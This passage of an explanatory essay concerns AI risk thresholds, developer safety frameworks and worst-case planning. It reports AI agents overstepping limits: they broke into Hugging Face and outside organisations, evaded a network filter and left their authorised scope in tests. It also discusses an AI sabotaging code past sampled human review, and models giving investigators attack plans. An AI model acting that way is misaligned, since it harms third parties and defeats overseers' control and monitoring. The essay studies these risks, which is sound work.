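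The typical superforecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 far lower, at 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. That risk would be within the British limit for an accident that kills 50 people. But regulators often require deadlier accidents to be rarer, and a common rule is that an accident ten times as deadly must be a tenth as likely. Extended to everyone alive, this rule lowers the British limit to about 1 in 820 billion a year. Nobody could demonstrate that a new technology meets that limit, so a regulator couldn't check compliance. The rule is more useful for disasters of intermediate size.

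AI developers also can't reach such figures by adding redundant systems, as aircraft makers do. Two independent hydraulic systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Two copies of an AI model aren't independent, because whatever fools one will probably fool the other, and a misaligned model might help its copy.

### Developers' danger levels and the pauses of 2026

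The companies' own frameworks mostly set capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is a much higher bar than the state laws set. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The framework does not specify what probability of severe harm OpenAI would accept.

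Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. A model that was too dangerous to continue could therefore become acceptable a year later because a rival had caught up.

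When companies did slow down in 2026, their danger levels were seldom the reason.

| Month | Step | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that lacked stronger controls | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical for hacking |
| August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold | Its agents broke into Hugging Face |
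| August | Anthropic reported that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three real organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | An agent got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

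The details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and reports by Reuters and the Press Trust of India. Accounts differ on the reason for the September training pause. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites, while Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* attributes it to safety concerns in general.

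Only the first step clearly followed from a danger level, and OpenAI took it before knowing that Astra had reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the highest level. Two days later it began releasing the model, but because of that rating it limited access to the strongest hacking abilities to a small group. Bad behaviour, by contrast, led to pauses.

Those responses are reasonable, because a company can restrict what customers do with an ability but cannot easily restrict a model that ignores its instructions. But the decisions to stop were largely improvised. A framework that measures only what a model can do would not have required OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and a company under more commercial pressure might have decided differently.

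### Designing for the worst case

Some safety researchers design their checks as if the AI were trying to defeat them, though they usually don't believe that it is. Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) lists several reasons for assuming the worst and argues that people confuse them. The list includes the cryptographer's reasons for assuming an opponent. Shlegeris warns against treating training as an opponent and says he has made this mistake himself.

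He also gives a reason to concentrate on bad scenarios even if they are unlikely. Suppose safety work shifts the odds of success along an S-shaped curve, so that a little progress matters most when success and failure are equally likely. On the usual form of this curve, the same progress does about 25 times as much good in a world with a 50 percent chance of disaster as in one with a 1 percent chance. Someone who puts a 5 percent chance on being in the first world and 95 percent on the second should still focus on the first. By the same reasoning, someone almost sure of disaster should concentrate on worlds that are better than expected.

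Many unlikely failures can also add up. Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely, for example, that a terrorist would join the team that labels training data. But if there were a hundred such possibilities, each with a 0.5 percent chance, there would be about a 39 percent chance of at least one happening. Finally, people tend to be too optimistic about their plans, so a deliberately pessimistic assumption may be closer to the truth.

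According to Shlegeris, another researcher, Mary Phuong, divides these into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to work on the cases where they do. Researchers who confuse the two can easily become much more pessimistic than the evidence justifies, because working for years on the assumption that every model is a saboteur provides no evidence about how many are.

Worst-case design is expensive. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 changes a day to a bank's software, and the bank's staff check 50 of them at random. If the AI makes honest mistakes in 2 percent of its changes, the staff will find about one a day and can soon estimate its error rate. But if the AI deliberately slips in one harmful change, there is a 95 percent chance they won't check it. Checking every change for 15 minutes might still not catch a well-disguised one, and it would take 250 hours a day, so the bank would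 have to pay more than 30 full-time reviewers even if the AI were cooperative.

An average-case assumption is better for honest mistakes, for failures the bank can easily reverse, and for estimating expected damage. A worst-case assumption is more appropriate for the few changes that could do irreversible harm, such as those that affect who can switch the AI off. The bank could check all of those and sample the rest, provided the AI doesn't decide which changes belong in which group.

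A worst-case standard can also be so strict that nothing meets it. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concentrates on a superintelligence that improves itself, because anyone who could control that could control weaker systems too. He concludes that full control is impossible and that partial safety is not enough when the stakes are existential. If he is right, this is a strong reason not to build such a system, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a design with a 1 percent chance of disaster and one with a 10 percent chance. He also warns that a worst-case scenario "is never the worst case", because planners leave out whatever they haven't thought of. His example is the assumption that extinction is the worst possible outcome, which ignores s-risks.

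### National registers and a pre-mortem

Emergency planners use the reasonable worst case to decide how large a disaster to prepare for. Britain's risk register also scores each scenario by its impact. In the 2020 edition, the highest of five levels for deaths began at just over 1,000, and the 50 deaths in California's law would have reached only the third level. A flood that killed 1,500 people and a pandemic that killed 800,000 would both score five for deaths. This matters little to officials who base their stockpiles on the scenario itself, but anyone who ranked risks by the scores alone would see no difference between the two.

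The register is also mainly a list of sudden emergencies. British planners treat slow problems separately as "chronic" risks, and in 2023 they put AI in that group. This gives gradual harm a place in government planning, which the American definitions don't. But chronic risks are harder to prepare for because no single event prompts officials to start.

Planners who cannot estimate probabilities sometimes start with impacts. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), a paper on AI in war, calls this "possibilistic" thinking and warns that it has its own biases. The official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed a "failure of imagination", a phrase that Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) applies to new technology. But people tend to imagine spectacular attacks, and governments that prepare for those may neglect common ones.

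In a pre-mortem, planners suppose that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to the decisions that allowed it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, does this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It includes two invented scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions. Its definition of a major event comes from the state AI laws.

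Stephen Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that the AI will probably be either a poorly protected commercial model or one that anyone can download. Companies that run a model on their own computers can combine training, filters and user monitoring, and he thinks the best do this well. These protections are much harder to apply to a model that people run for themselves. He says downloadable models reliably trail the leaders by about six months, and suggests that one might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. He sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research and there has been no major incident so far.

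However, some evidence suggests that the protections can fail. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. Carrying out an attack takes much more than a plan, but the result makes it less safe to assume that a well-known company's model won't be involved in one.

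Others doubt that terrorists will want such weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* points out that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. These weapons are reliable, while a failed experiment wastes money and embarrasses the group. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, writes of a "history of hype". His best example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had scientists and plenty of money but killed only 13 people when it released nerve gas in the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995.

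Bergen is persuasive about mass destruction but less so about the pre-mortem. The Tokyo attack also severely injured about 50 people, so it would probably have met the threshold in the state laws. A group helped by AI would only have to do as much harm as Aum did. Still, the history suggests that the first major event is more likely to resemble Tokyo than a global plague.

### What happens when people publish worst cases

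Readers often take a worst case for a forecast. Around 2011, climate researchers published a set of pathways to show how the climate would respond to different amounts of greenhouse gas. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed an enormous expansion of coal use and led to nearly 5 °C of warming by 2100. It was useful partly because strong warming makes the effects easier to tell apart from natural variation. But the pathways came without probabilities, so readers were left to guess how likely each one was, and many studies and news reports called RCP8.5 "business as usual". In 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that this was misleading, since the policies of the time put the world on course for about 3 °C.

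Something similar happened during the Covid-19 pandemic. When the British government announced a lockdown in October 2020, officials showed a chart in which one scenario reached 4,000 deaths a day. The modellers had already produced lower figures, and the statistics regulator criticised the lack of published data behind the chart. Exaggerations like these give people a reason to dismiss the next warning. Breakthrough Journal describes a similar cycle in AI, with breathless reports about agents and then "debunkings" that blame poor programming or weak security.

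AI companies also publish worst cases for legal reasons. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", according to the Harvard Gazette. Companies list dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is. But it's hard to dismiss as legal caution alone, because several of the company's leaders say much the same in public.

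Fear of a worst case can make governments take dangerous steps. In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles within a few years. The United States hurried to build its own, and satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. After the attacks of 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly said that the government had to respond to even a 1 percent chance of al-Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Bergen points out that the war helped bring some of Saddam Hussein's officials together with al-Qaeda, creating al-Qaeda in Iraq.

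Stories about AI could have the same effect, depending on who loses in them. If the worst case is that China gets superintelligence first, American readers have a reason to hurry, and the same story with the countries swapped gives Chinese readers a reason to hurry too. If the worst case is that nobody can control the system, both have a reason to slow down. *AI 2027* contains both dangers, so governments could draw either lesson from it. The scenario can't determine which one they choose, but it could make the shared danger more obvious.

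Worst cases are still worth studying. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected catastrophic climate change. This is consistent with the complaint about RCP8.5, because researchers used that one extreme emissions pathway very often but said much less about how severe warming would affect food supplies, wars and governments. Severe warming could also follow from moderate emissions if the climate is more sensitive than most scientists expect.

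Research on AI has a similar gap. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* argues that work on preventing the very worst outcomes is important and feasible, and that it is neglected because most of the field concentrates on aligning AI with human values. Extinction gets far more attention than s-risks, but that attention hasn't always meant careful study. The AIxrisks review found complete paths to an existential catastrophe in only a small share of the documents it screened. If more paths were worked out, sceptics could criticise specific claims and officials could try to prevent specific events. Researchers have good reason to keep the details of biological and cyber attacks private, though, because a complete account might help an attacker.
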